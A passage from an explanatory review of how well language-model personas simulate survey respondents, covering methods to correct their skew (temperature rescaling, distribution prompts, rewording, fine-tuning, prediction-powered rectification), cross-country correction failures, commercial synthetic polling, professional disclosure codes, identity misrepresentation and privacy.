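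5. Widen the spread of the predicted answers without moving their mean.

The last step is necessary because the value personas' answers still varied much less than people's. Raising the temperature to T makes the probability of answer k proportional to p_k^(1/T), where p_k is its original probability. This widens the spread but usually pulls the mean toward the middle of the scale. Abels and colleagues therefore add a second factor:

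q_k ∝ p_k^(1/T) · exp(β r_k),

where r_k is the number of the answer on the scale. They choose β so that the new mean equals the old one:

Σ r_k q_k = Σ r_k p_k.

They set T for each question using human answers to the other questions. In an invented example with a five-point scale and T = 2, the probabilities change as follows:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
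| Original prediction | 25% | 64% | 9% | 1% | 1% | 1.89 | 0.68 |
| Higher temperature only | 28% | 44% | 17% | 6% | 6% | 2.17 | 1.07 |
| Higher temperature with the mean held fixed | 37% | 45% | 13% | 3% | 2% | 1.89 | 0.91 |

This step doesn't change the personas' average answer, so it can't correct a progressive skew. The extra spread also contains no new information about which people disagree.

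Any correction of the average has to come from the personas. Abels and colleagues tested value personas on 12 models, including versions of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3, in ten countries and territories. For most combinations of model and country, these personas predicted average answers more accurately than prompts that gave a country's name or a person's demographic traits. The gains were largest for countries that are probably rare in training data, such as Ghana, and smaller for Britain because the simpler prompts already worked fairly well there. As a result, the accuracy gap between well-represented and poorly represented countries shrank considerably.

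Including a measure of whether people put free speech and political participation ahead of order and stable prices improved the predictions for Japan and Sweden but made them worse for Colombia and Puerto Rico. Predictions were also less accurate when the prompts left out qualifications that stopped the model from drawing broader conclusions, such as inferring general conservatism from a view on homosexuality.

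The test was probably easier than many practical uses. Its topics included how important religion is and whether divorce is justifiable, which are closely related to the values in the personas. A persona might do worse on an unfamiliar tax proposal. The researchers also compared their method only with other prompts, so we don't know whether a simple statistical model fitted to the same ten answers would have done as well.

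The method requires a lot of human data in advance: individual answers to the ten value questions from a representative sample of the target population, and answers to other questions for setting T. The WVS provides these for many countries. Elsewhere, researchers would have to run a survey first, though a small one might be enough, because accuracy improved quickly with the first few personas and then leveled off.

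### Asking for the whole distribution

When a model gives only its most likely answer, its answers can leave out disagreement among respondents that it is able to describe. Asking it for the probability of every answer mainly addresses this missing variation.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, compared the two kinds of prompt on ten questions from the American General Social Survey and 16 WVS questions in 63 countries. Both prompts gave the model a respondent's demographic traits. The researchers scored the match between the human distribution P and the simulated distribution Q with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

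JS = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M), where M = (P + Q)/2.

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no answers in common. If people split evenly between two answers and every persona gives the same one, it is 0.31. The table gives the range for Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B:

| Survey | One answer | A probability for every answer |
|---|---|---|
| General Social Survey | 0.072–0.090 | 0.011–0.017 |
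| World Values Survey | 0.274–0.382 | 0.037–0.046 |

The improvement was large in both surveys, but a fourth, smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, failed to give a usable distribution 85% of the time on the WVS questions. Across nine tasks, *BehaviorBench* (2026) also found that distributions a model stated directly tended to be more accurate than those built from repeated individual answers.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence doesn't measure the direction of an error, so these results don't show how much progressive skew remained. They also don't show that the models predicted individuals' answers better. On the WVS questions, a model's most probable answer matched the person's real answer at most 27.7% of the time. The most common answer among real people with similar traits matched it 38.8% of the time. Finding that answer requires human responses to the same question, which a researcher with a new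 question wouldn't have, but the gap shows how much information the models missed.

Stereotypes often persisted too. Chen and colleagues calculated the share of the variation in answers that lies between groups, then subtracted the human share from the model's. A positive result means that the model's answers depend more on group membership than people's do. In the WVS, the median excess for Llama 3.3 70B fell from 13.6 percentage points with single answers to 5.4 with distributions. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, it barely changed in the WVS (10.7 to 10.3) and rose in the American survey (8.1 to 10.4).

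Asking for a distribution also gives a researcher different information. Grief-Albert and colleagues distinguish estimating a population's answers directly from emulating the population by collecting answers from simulated individuals. A direct estimate may be enough to find out how many people support a policy, but separate estimates for two questions don't show whether the supporters of one policy also support the other.

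### Rewording the question

Rewording can reduce a skew toward socially desirable answers, though the effect so far is modest and depends on the model. Chapala and colleagues asked how "this respondent" would assess an issue instead of asking directly for the persona's opinion. In four of their ten questions, they also replaced evaluative words such as "good" and "bad" with more neutral language. They then measured the change in the absolute desirability gap, averaged over the nine questions with a socially desirable answer:

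| Model | Gap before rewording | Change | 95% interval across questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.314 | −0.065 | −0.124 to −0.006 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.198 | −0.050 | −0.101 to 0.000 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.178 | +0.043 | −0.052 to +0.138 |

The gap shrank by about a quarter for GPT-4.1-mini. It fell most on racial diversity and refugees, by more than 0.15. The average improvement might not carry over to other questions because only nine were tested, but the third-person wording alone reduced GPT-4.1-mini's gap more consistently than the full set of changes.

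For Llama 3.1 70B, the rewording sometimes moved the personas' answers further from people's. The personas already supported same-sex marriage less often than people did, and the new wording made them oppose it more. On gender roles, they already chose the socially desirable answer slightly too often, and the rewording made them choose it more. Researchers therefore need human answers to check whether rewording moves a given model in the right direction.

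Other changes to the wording did not reliably help. Telling GPT-4.1-mini to value logic and evidence increased its gap by 0.042, and reverse-coded items gave unstable results. Paraphrasing also had not removed the bias in Salecha and colleagues' personality tests.

Chapala and colleagues also tried their rewording on a later American survey and on WVS data from three other Western populations, and it helped on only some of the questions. They did not test it outside the West, so its effect there is unknown.

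### Example answers and extra detail

Giving the model examples of real answers can improve its estimates of both the average answer and the differences between people. *Can Large Language Models Substitute Participant-Based Survey Studies?* compared four kinds of prompt for ChatGPT-4o and found that human examples consistently brought its answers closest to people's. Telling it to be skeptical to reduce bias also helped, while demographic roles and step-by-step reasoning did poorly. However, a set of real answers already gives a rough estimate of the population's average, so personas are only worth adding if they improve on that estimate.

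Adding answers to other questions to the prompt is a stricter test, since the model can't simply copy them. Garzón and colleagues found that this made the personas' financial knowledge somewhat more realistic. The format also matters, as Abels and colleagues found that the ten value answers worked much less well when given directly as examples than when turned into sentences.

More detail should help if it comes from the person whose answer the model is predicting. Let Y be the answer, X the person's basic traits and Z an additional fact about them. Knowing Z can't make the best possible prediction worse, on average:

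E[Var(Y | X, Z)] ≤ E[Var(Y | X)].

If a model invents Z from X alone, Z contains no further information about the real person. The simulated answer then depends on the model's assumptions about both the detail and the answer:

P_model(Y | X) = Σ P_model(Z | X) · P_model(Y | X, Z), summed over possible details Z.

An error in the first factor can shift the average even if the second factor is perfect. For example, model-written life stories moved simulated elections toward the Democrats.

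*Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?* (2026) tested both recorded and generated answers as persona details, using linked answers from the American Trends Panel and Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities. For example, a simulator can predict whether someone has a car loan from the person's recorded answer about debt or from an answer it generated itself. Recorded answers improved the predictions in several comparisons, though the links between answers were still sometimes too strong or too weak. Generated answers had mixed effects on how realistic the combinations of answers were.

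Adding a true detail to a persona can make its answers less accurate if the model gives that detail too much weight. Among the Americans studied by Chen and colleagues, political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in confidence in banks, but among the personas they explained up to 67%. Including a person's politics can therefore make the persona's answer about banks worse. This would explain why the qualified sentences in the value personas helped, and it may be one reason simple prompts did as well as detailed ones in the Gulf study.

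## Can data from real respondents correct it?

Researchers can use real people's answers to fine-tune the model, which changes how every persona answers, or they can leave the model alone and correct the final estimate (rectification). Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, point out that fine-tuning, like better prompting, offers no statistical guarantee about a new question. Rectification offers one under stated conditions, but it needs human answers to the same question the researcher is asking.

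### Fine-tuning on past experiments

In survey fine-tuning, each training example pairs a persona and a question with the answer the real respondent gave. Training raises the probability that the model gives these answers.

Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, assembled 2.9 million answers from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments. They trained models on 170 of the experiments and tested them on the other 40. In the table, distance is the Wasserstein distance on a scale rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and accuracy is 100% minus the average error as a share of the scale:

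| Source of the answers | Distance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every answer equally likely | 0.203 | 61.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.205 | 72.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, fine-tuned | 0.151 | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | 0.174 | 72.9% |
| GPT-4o with five human answers in the prompt | 0.161 | 73.2% |
| Random resamples of the real answers | 0.125 | – |

Before fine-tuning, Qwen's answers matched the distribution of human answers no better than random guesses did. Fine-tuning closed about two thirds of the gap between Qwen and the resampled human answers. The fine-tuned model's advantage over GPT-4o was smaller when GPT-4o's prompt included a few human answers to a similar question.

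Individual accuracy fell, as it usually does when the spread of answers becomes more realistic. Another training method, which contrasted people who had answered the same question differently, raised accuracy to 74.0% but reduced the distance only to 0.181.

The fine-tuned model's average signed bias was at most about 15% of the scale in either direction, because it can't exceed the Wasserstein distance.

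Fine-tuning helped less as the test moved further from the training data. With the best training method in each case, it reduced another model's distance by 71% for new versions of an experiment whose questions were in the training data, 49% for new questions within an experiment in the training data, and 30% for entirely new experiments.

Fine-tuning also reduced the average distance across demographic groups by 28.5%, but it reduced the gap between the best- and worst-represented groups by only 10.6%, so the gap grew relative to the average distance. All the participants were American, so the study can't show whether the gains carry over to other countries.

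### New countries and new questions

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, tested this with the World Values Survey. Their prompts named a country but described no individual, and they trained models to predict how the country's people had split between the answers. If s_k is the share of people who chose answer k and q_k is the model's probability for it, the training penalty is

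Σ s_k ln(s_k / q_k),

which is 0 when the two distributions match.

The training data covered 46 countries and about 150 questions. Cao and colleagues held back eight African countries, 11 countries with medium-sized economies and a later part of the questionnaire. They scored each prediction as 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, so a perfect match scores 1. They also repeated the tests with a randomly chosen country in place of the right one. The table gives the scores for Llama 3 8B Instruct:

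| Test | Before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned, random country named | Fine-tuned, right country named |
|---|---|---|---|
| African countries, familiar questions | 0.650 | 0.826 | 0.881 |
| African countries, new questions | 0.589 | 0.751 | 0.783 |
| Training countries, new questions | 0.585 | 0.756 | 0.777 |

The model did worse on new questions than on new countries. On new questions, it did as well for the African countries as for the countries in its training data, which is encouraging for populations that surveys rarely reach.

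However, about three quarters of the improvement for Africa on familiar questions, and more than four fifths on new ones, remained when the prompt named a random country. The model had mainly learned how people anywhere tend to answer such questions. This helps to the extent that Nigerians or Egyptians answer like everyone else, but non-WEIRD populations most need a correction on questions where their views differ from other people's.

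The fine-tuned models' predictions also varied less between countries than people's answers do. On a Pew survey the model had not seen, fine-tuning raised the Llama model's score from 0.617 to 0.767 in a sample of ten training countries. Cao and colleagues still advise against using such models to simulate surveys for now. Fine-tuning can also improve the match with people's answers while making the simulated respondents too alike. Ziaei's survey training cut the average Wasserstein distance from 0.69 to 0.55, but it preserved little of the human variation in Nigeria.

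### How rectification works

Rectification leaves the personas' answers as they are and measures their average error on a small sample of real people. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced the general method in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). Let P_N be the mean answer of N personas that represent the population, H_n the mean answer of n real people, and P_n the mean answer of the personas built from those same n people. The rectified estimate is

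θ̂ = P_N + (H_n − P_n).

In an invented example, 72% of 5,000 personas support a policy. The researcher also asks 200 real people, of whom 55% support it, while 70% of their own personas do. The personas overstate support by 15 percentage points in this sample, so the corrected estimate is

72% + (55% − 70%) = 57%.

The estimate differs from the 55% in the human sample because the personas for those 200 people were slightly less supportive than the full set of personas. This suggests that the sample included, by chance, slightly too many people from groups that tend to oppose the policy, so the formula adjusts for it.

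The estimate is unbiased, however wrong the personas are, if both sets of personas represent the same population. P_N and P_n then have the same expected value, so their expected values cancel out and leave that of H_n, which is the true population mean.

This holds only if the 200 people are a random sample of the population that the 5,000 personas represent, or the researcher weights them to match it. The model and prompt must be the same for both sets, and the researcher can't have used the 200 people's answers to train the model. If respondents distorted their answers to look good, the corrected results will include that distortion.

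### When personas add precision

An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. If the 5,000 personas and the 200 people are separate samples, the standard error is

SE = √[Var(p)/N + Var(h − p)/n],

where h and p are again the answers of a person and the matching persona. Extra personas shrink only the first term, which is already tiny in the example. The second depends on how well each persona tracks its own person.

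*PPI++* (2023) added a weight, λ, which lets the researcher rely less on poor personas:

θ̂ = H_n + λ(P_N − P_n).

With λ = 1, this is the original formula, and with λ = 0, it is just the human average. The standard error becomes

SE = √[λ²Var(p)/N + Var(h − λp)/n].

The table applies both versions to the invented example. The 200 people alone give a standard error of 3.5 percentage points.

| People whose persona gives a different answer | Correlation between people and personas | Standard error, λ = 1 | Standard error, best λ |
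|---|---|---|---|
| 30 of 200 | 0.72 | 2.6 points | 2.5 points |
| 50 of 200 | 0.50 | 3.4 points | 3.1 points |
| 96 of 200 | 0 | 4.8 points | 3.5 points |

In the top row, adding the personas makes the 200 interviews as informative as about 400. In the bottom row, a persona's answer doesn't help predict the real person's answer, so the full correction adds noise and the best weight is zero.

With a very large number of personas and the best weight, the variance falls by a fraction equal to the squared correlation, ρ². With a correlation of 0.2, 200 people therefore give the same precision as about 208 people would without personas. In Wang's European data, the median correlation within countries was at most 0.028, which would make 200 people equivalent to at most 200.2.

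Personas that all give the same answer add nothing to the human data. GPT-4o's Kenyan personas all answered 1 on whether a man may beat his wife, while the human average was 3.44. Rectification would give 1 + (3.44 − 1) = 3.44, which removes the whole skew but is the same number a survey without personas would have produced. Post-trained models often lose more of the variation in answers outside WEIRD countries, so their personas may add the least precision where human data are hardest to collect.

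The gain can be small in real surveys. In *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys*, Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026) applied the weighted method to 68 behavioral economics questions with GPT-4o and 133 political questions with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Compared with using human answers alone, it reduced the average squared error by 3.6% for the economics questions and 1.5% for the political ones. The best weight was zero for 26 of the 68 economics questions and 40 of the 133 political ones.

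Ye and Yoganarasimhan gained more by changing how many people answered each question. Let A be the variance that remains in people's answers after the best use of the personas. If every question is equally important and costs the same to ask, the number of people for each should be proportional to √A. A question with A = 0.25 should get two and a half times as many people as one with A = 0.04. They predicted A for new questions from earlier surveys, which brought the total reductions in squared error to 11.4% and 10.5%. A pollster might get some of this gain without personas by asking more people the questions on which opinions vary most.

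Larger gains are possible when a model predicts individuals well. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) used a related method in experiments and, in one setting, improved precision as much as adding nearly 50% more participants would have. A gain that large would require a correlation of almost 0.6 in the formula above.

### Tests with small human samples

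Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, compared fine-tuning and rectification on three American survey questions about what people had eaten in the past day, whether they lived better than their parents had at the same age, and how well Supreme Court justices kept politics out of their decisions. They used GPT-4o mini and three small open models, and corrected each estimate with 100 human answers.

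The table averages the results over the three questions. The error is a percentage of the true value, and the last column shows how many extra human answers the personas were worth with the weight that minimized the estimated variance:

| How the model produced answers | Uncorrected error | Error, λ = 1 | Error, tuned λ | Gain from personas, tuned λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on earlier answers in the same survey | 34.7% | 7.3% | 2.8% | 1.7% |
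| Fine-tuned on other American opinion surveys | 86.2% | 19.1% | 3.5% | 1.3% |
| Prompted with demographic traits | 55.6% | 11.2% | 4.3% | 4.0% |
| Prompted with traits and a summary of earlier answers | 50.8% | 9.3% | 5.4% | 6.9% |

Krsteski and colleagues summarize the bias of uncorrected simulation as 24% to 86%. The 24% comes from a simple baseline that used random answers or the previous day's meals, so the range for the language models was 35% to 86%.

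Rectification removed most of this error, but mainly by relying on real respondents instead of the personas. The tuned weight given to the personas averaged between 0.05 and 0.3, depending on the question. Giving them full weight made the estimates less precise, as if the researchers had interviewed only 57 to 68 people instead of 100. With a tuned weight, the largest average gain was 14%, on the food question.

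The errors that remained after tuning don't show that the method is biased. Suppose answers to the question about living standards, which averaged 3.16, had a standard deviation of 1.2. The average answer from 100 randomly chosen people would typically miss the true value by about 3% by chance alone.

The researchers also used the food survey to test how to divide 1,000 human answers between fine-tuning and rectification. The error was lowest when 20% went to fine-tuning and 80% to rectification. Putting 80% into fine-tuning gave the largest gain in precision, but also more error and much more uncertainty.

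The same answers can't serve both purposes. A model that has memorized the 200 people's answers makes H_n − P_n equal to zero, even if it is badly wrong about everyone else. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, demonstrated this with a South Korean survey about COVID-19. They used 74 respondents to correct predictions for the other 1,392, who had rated how accurate 18 false and 18 true claims were on a scale from 1 to 4:

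| Source of the ratings | False claims, before → after rectification | True claims, before → after rectification |
|---|---|---|
| People | 2.04 | 3.13 |
| Personas, all claims in one prompt | 1.77 → 2.12 | 3.45 → 3.08 |
| Personas, one claim per prompt, with human examples | 2.02 → 2.11 | 3.13 → 3.07 |
| Model fine-tuned on the same 74 people | 1.57 → 1.58 | 3.21 → 3.19 |

Rectification helped the least accurate personas and made the most accurate ones slightly worse. Both sets ended up with almost the same averages, which suggests the corrected estimates mostly reflected the 74 people. Rectification removed almost none of the fine-tuned model's error.

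### Can one country's correction work in another?

If country B has no recent survey, a researcher might correct its estimate using the bias measured in country A. If b_A and b_B are the personas' signed biases in the two countries, subtracting b_A from B's estimate leaves an error of b_B − b_A. This improves the estimate only if the two biases differ by less than the size of b_B.

The averages reported in *LLMs and Cultural Values* show how badly this can fail. Suppose a researcher wants to correct the models' estimates of how justifiable Turks consider homosexuality and divorce, from 1 (never) to 10 (always), but has human answers only from the Netherlands or China:

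| Estimate for Turkey | Homosexuality | Divorce |
|---|---|---|
| People's actual average | 2.08 | 4.40 |
| Models, uncorrected | 7.87 | 5.84 |
| With the Dutch correction | 6.92 | 7.10 |
| With the Chinese correction | 1.80 | 2.67 |

The Dutch correction barely reduces the error in the Turkish estimate on homosexuality and nearly doubles it on divorce, where the models' errors for the Netherlands and Turkey ran in opposite directions. The Chinese correction works well on homosexuality but makes the divorce estimate worse. A researcher with no Turkish answers couldn't tell which result to trust.

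Fine-tuning can fail in the same way. In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) asked personas from the United States, Slovakia and China how important God is in their lives. They fine-tuned Bielik, a Polish model, on the most common answers of five American groups to 236 questions unrelated to religion. Its error on the religion question then fell by 16.8% for personas from those groups and by 10.4% for Slovak personas, but rose by 50.2% for Chinese personas.

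Before training, Bielik made the American personas too secular. Training raised its answers in general, which also suited Slovaks, who average 6.4 on the ten-point scale, close to the American 6.7. But the Chinese average is 2.8, so the same shift made Chinese personas too religious. The five worst-represented groups were all American before training and all older Chinese people afterward. The average change across all the groups left out of training was not statistically significant, so a single overall score would have hidden the worse results for Chinese personas.

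Training on the target country's own answers didn't always reduce error either. When Czolgowski and Iyasele fine-tuned a small Qwen model on answers from five Chinese groups, its error rose by 13.9% for those groups and by 27.6% for other Chinese personas, but fell by 13.5% for Americans. The study tested only one question, and larger models might respond differently.

A national correction can also fail for groups within the country. In Krsteski and colleagues' food survey, rectification reduced the error for six of the seven groups tested, including men (from 13.9% to 8.7%), but increased it for women from 4.6% to 7.3%. A researcher who wants reliable figures for women, a religious minority or a rural region needs enough real respondents from that group to measure the bias in its simulated answers.

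Data from real respondents are unevenly distributed across countries. The survey wave that Cao and colleagues used included only eight African countries. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that rectification also requires knowing the traits of many more people than the researcher interviews. A census can supply these traits, but some countries have no recent census.

But where the skew is large, a very small local sample can be more accurate than a correction borrowed from another country. The standard deviation of answers on a ten-point scale can't exceed 4.5, so the average of 20 randomly chosen Turks would have a standard error of at most about 1 point. The Dutch correction for the question about homosexuality leaves an error of 4.8 points. It is hard, though, to choose the 20 people at random from the whole population, and not just from students or internet users.

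## What harm can the skew do, and should it always be removed?

A skewed persona does no harm until someone acts on its answers. Companies, pollsters and governments have started to use personas, but there is much more evidence that the answers are wrong than that they have harmed anyone. It is also unclear what a correction should aim for, because many people would object to a chatbot that repeated a population's prejudices, while a researcher may need a persona that does.

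### Who uses synthetic respondents

One of the best-funded sellers is Simile, a start-up that builds simulated people from data about real ones. It raised $100 million in February 2026, according to its law firm, Latham & Watkins (2026). Index Ventures' *Simulating Society at Scale* (2026) announced another $200 million in July and listed CVS, Deloitte, Wealthfront and Gallup as customers. Index led the first round, so it has an interest in describing the business favorably. Simile's *The Simulation Company* describes the product as a way to preview "products, policies, and other choices affecting millions of people".

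Simile also advertises access to niche populations and hard-to-engage groups, who may be the people personas represent worst. *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026), a report for the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), suggests that the more expensive a population is to reach, the less accurate its synthetic responses are likely to be.

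Pollsters are more cautious. Morris and colleagues report that Gallup has begun researching whether personas could work for its business. Wang, Shan and Ku's *Necessary for What?* (2026) reports that Pew Research Center built personas of its own survey panelists in 2026. But Pew's vice president of methods says in *Pew Research warns AI-generated polling and fake respondents threaten survey accuracy* (2026) that Pew does not use AI to simulate public opinion. The policy consultancy Strategy& recommends personas for early tests of policies in the Gulf.

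Some vendors sell samples with no human respondents. Rothschild and colleagues consider this particularly risky compared with using personas to fill gaps in human data.

### How a wrong answer becomes a bad decision

*Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (Kutzner, Kacperski and colleagues, 2026) discusses an electricity tariff that encourages people to charge their cars when renewable power is plentiful. A household with its own charger can change when it charges fairly easily, but one that depends on public chargers may not be able to.

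Suppose a government wants to know whether electric car owners would support making this tariff compulsory. In this invented example, 70% of them have a charger at home:

| | Support, charger at home | Support, no charger at home | Total support |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80% | 20% | 62% |
| Personas that overstate support | 85% | 65% | 79% |
| Personas that understate support | 55% | 15% | 43% |
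| Personas with the right total but no group differences | 62% | 62% | 62% |

If the personas overstate support, so that opposition appears to be 21% instead of 38%, the government may go ahead without helping the households that can't adapt. If they understate support, the government may drop a policy that most owners want. GPT-4 personas overstated support for sustainability in the United States but understated it in the Gulf, so the same model could lead to opposite mistakes in different countries.

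The error in the last row is the hardest to notice, because a comparison with a national poll would show a perfect match. The government wouldn't learn that four out of five owners without a home charger oppose the tariff, and these owners would probably pay more under it.

Personas can also hide disagreement when the question isn't political. Dalloul and Pfeifer compared answers from five models, including GPT-4o, with surveys of inflation expectations, according to *LLM Survey Simulation, Synthetic Panels, and AI Across the Survey Lifecycle* (2026). The models' average was within a percentage point of the human average. But 44% to 70% of people gave answers more than three points from the most common one, while almost none of the simulated respondents did. A central bank that relied on the simulation would overlook households that expect very high inflation.

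Even accurate answers about support might not predict what people do. Kutzner and colleagues point out that people often fail to use a service because they don't know about it, don't understand it or can't manage the process. Models trained to answer helpfully have trouble imitating these difficulties, so their personas may overstate how many people would sign up, especially in the groups that need the most help.

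### What has happened in practice

In the clearest public case, the news site Axios reported in March 2026 that a majority of people trust their doctors and nurses, but the respondents had been simulated by Aaru, a start-up, for an organization called Heartland Forward. Silver Bulletin's *AI polls are fake polls* says Aaru has received a $1 billion valuation. According to the polling site 50+1, the results looked like those of any other poll, including the claim that 43.6% of Americans understood that their country has a higher maternal mortality rate than its peers.

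Tangermann reports in *Chat, Who's Gonna Win the Election?* that Axios later added a note saying Aaru is an AI simulation research firm. The original story misled readers about the source of the figures, whether or not the figures were accurate. Weatherby and Recht go further in *This Is What Will Ruin Public Opinion Polling for Good* and call the findings made up.

Silver Bulletin describes another case, in which the Public Sentiment Institute added 114 AI agents to an online sample of 373 people. The agents made up 23% of the combined sample. If all answers counted equally and the agents were 20 percentage points too progressive on a question, they would shift the overall result by almost 5 points.

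There seems to be no documented case yet of a government adopting or dropping a policy because its personas were skewed. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because companies rarely publish their internal research, and a client that uses personas to avoid paying for a human survey has no human answers to compare them with. If a policy later proves unpopular, it may be hard to tell whether the cause was the personas, the policy's design or a change in public opinion.

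### What professional bodies require

Professional bodies have mainly responded with rules on disclosure. In June 2026, AAPOR's members amended *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) to state that AI-generated responses are not research participants. Researchers should not call such data a "poll" or "survey", and they must explain how they generated it. If they combine people and personas, they must say so and report the number of human responses. Under these rules, the Axios story could not have called Aaru's results a poll, and the Public Sentiment Institute would have to report its 373 human responses separately.

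The ICC/Esomar international code (2025), which more than 60 research associations recognize, requires researchers to tell clients when they use synthetic personas and how much human oversight there was. Researchers must also disclose any significant use of synthetic data when they publish findings. Under the Insights Association's *Code in Action*, researchers should not present synthetic data as equivalent to human responses without appropriate validation.

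These codes depend largely on self-regulation, so a technology company outside the professional bodies may ignore them. Disclosure also doesn't make an estimate more accurate. Readers learn that 23% of a sample was artificial, but not which way the artificial answers lean.

### Speaking for other people

Personas can also misrepresent a group by answering as outsiders imagine its members would. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson tested this in *Large language models that replace human participants* (2024), with 3,200 participants and 16 American identities. Some participants answered as themselves, and others imitated a group they didn't belong to. The researchers then checked whether written answers from four models, including GPT-4, were closer to the real answers or to the imitations.

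They used six measures of similarity for each model. The table shows how often the personas' answers were significantly closer to the imitations:

| Persona | What life is like in America | Political questions |
|---|---|---|
| White person | 23 of 24 comparisons | 15 of 48 |
| Person with impaired vision | 18 of 24 | 27 of 48 |
| Non-binary person | 16 of 24 | 32 of 48 |

For example, when GPT-4 was asked about immigration in the persona of someone with impaired vision, it wrote that it couldn't fully see images of crowds at the border. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson think this happens because people rarely state their own identity when they write, which means that much of the text naming a group comes from outsiders. This would also explain the result for White personas, since White Americans seldom mention their own race.

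The models also portrayed members of each group as too alike. The researchers sorted the responses into five categories, and 100 answers to a question from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 typically covered only three. Raising the temperature did not bring the variety up to human levels, even at 1.4, where GPT-4's text became nonsensical. Replacing a label such as "Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre often brought the answers closer to those of real Black participants, but did not remove the problem.

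The researchers tested models from 2023 and only American identities, so the exact figures may not apply to newer models or other countries. They expect the problems to persist as long as developers train models mainly to predict online text. These errors don't have to lean progressive or conservative, so correcting a persona's average political position could leave them in place.

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson argue that the errors are especially harmful to groups that others have long spoken for. For example, parents and carers of autistic people have often called for medical treatment, while autistic people have asked for accommodations and less stigma. Researchers have also blindfolded sighted people to simulate blindness instead of involving blind people.

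Even a simulation that gave exactly the right percentages would be open to the objection that the people it described had no part in producing them. A real respondent can refuse to answer, object to the question or raise a problem that the researcher hadn't considered. A persona might generate a similar objection, but it wouldn't come from someone with a stake in the outcome.

In a random sample, everyone has some chance of being asked, and the answers come from people who will live with the decision. Replacing respondents with personas removes both, even if the simulation is good. One could reply that most people lose little, since they never take part in a given survey anyway. The objection is also weaker when personas don't replace anyone, as when a researcher tests a questionnaire before giving it to people. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson accept that personas may be justified for such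 pilot studies, or when taking part would distress people.

### Validation by group and with less personal data

Kutzner and colleagues propose that the evidence researchers provide should depend on how they plan to use the personas:

| Use | What the personas should match in each relevant group |
|---|---|
| Exploring ideas or testing questions | People's average answers, the spread of their answers, and their reactions to wording and question order |
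| Replacing people in a comparison | All of the above, plus the links between answers and the effects of known interventions, with a human sample to correct the results |
| Predicting behavior or allocating resources | What people actually do |

For the tariff, this means comparing the personas' predictions with meter readings, not just with survey answers about willingness to change charging times. Researchers should choose the groups before seeing the results and report the worst-represented group as well as the average. The proposal's 12-item checklist also covers who carried out the validation and whether they have ties to the seller. Kutzner and colleagues disclose that Artificial Societies, a company that sells simulated audiences, funded part of their work and that four of the seven authors founded the company or work for it.

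The main difficulty is that checking a group's personas requires data from real members of that group, which the buyer often hoped to avoid collecting. A random sample of 30 people is too small, because a percentage based on it has a margin of error of up to about 18 points.

Collecting data about small groups can also threaten their privacy. Wang, Shan and Ku examined how much personal information a model needs to answer new questions on behalf of real survey respondents. They used two American surveys and 14 models, including GPT-4.1. Each prompt contained eight of a person's earlier answers, with or without 15 demographic traits such as income, religion and ethnicity.

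For the 11 open models, adding the traits improved the typical model's predictions of individual answers by only 1% to 3% and brought estimates for the whole population less than 1 percentage point closer to the real results. Traits taken from a random census record helped the population estimates about as much as the person's own. The right traits did improve comparisons between groups. In the Pew survey, the share of real group differences that the typical model reproduced rose from 22.6% to 41.8% with the respondent's own traits, but fell to 11.6% with another respondent's.

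The models did worst on some of the most sensitive traits. Roman Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government isn't responsible for providing adequate retirement income. Even when the prompt stated each person's religion, seven of the 11 models made atheists more likely than Catholics to say this. Disclosing someone's religion can therefore reduce their privacy and still lead a model to misrepresent what people of that religion think.

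Wang, Shan and Ku recommend testing which estimates improve with personal data and giving the model only the traits needed for those estimates. Analysts can still use the traits withheld from the model to check the results by group. Withholding traits only partly protects respondents' privacy. Four demographic traits alone uniquely identified 0.1% of the Pew respondents, but four traits combined with eight earlier answers uniquely identified 90%.

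### What should a correction aim for?

Closer agreement with a population's answers isn't always an improvement in a model's own answers. Zhou and colleagues' study of five models, described earlier, also checked whether the models' survey answers conflicted with human rights. Three language models judged each answer against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and three regional charters, and the majority decided. The table shows the percentage of answers that they judged to violate at least one article:

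| Charter | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 3 | BLOOM | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Declaration | 13.9 | 11.9 | 14.7 | 15.6 | 14.0 |
| Southeast Asian (ASEAN) | 16.7 | 13.5 | 15.8 | 14.2 | 13.7 |
| Arab | 13.0 | 10.8 | 16.4 | 12.3 | 15.4 |
| African | 15.3 | 13.1 | 16.2 | 15.2 | 15.6 |

BLOOM's answers were the least similar to those of people in WEIRD countries, and they violated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights most often. For example, one answer agreed that "a man who cannot father children is not a real man". Zhou and colleagues conclude that closeness to WEIRD values isn't always a fault, since some of those values support equality and individual rights.

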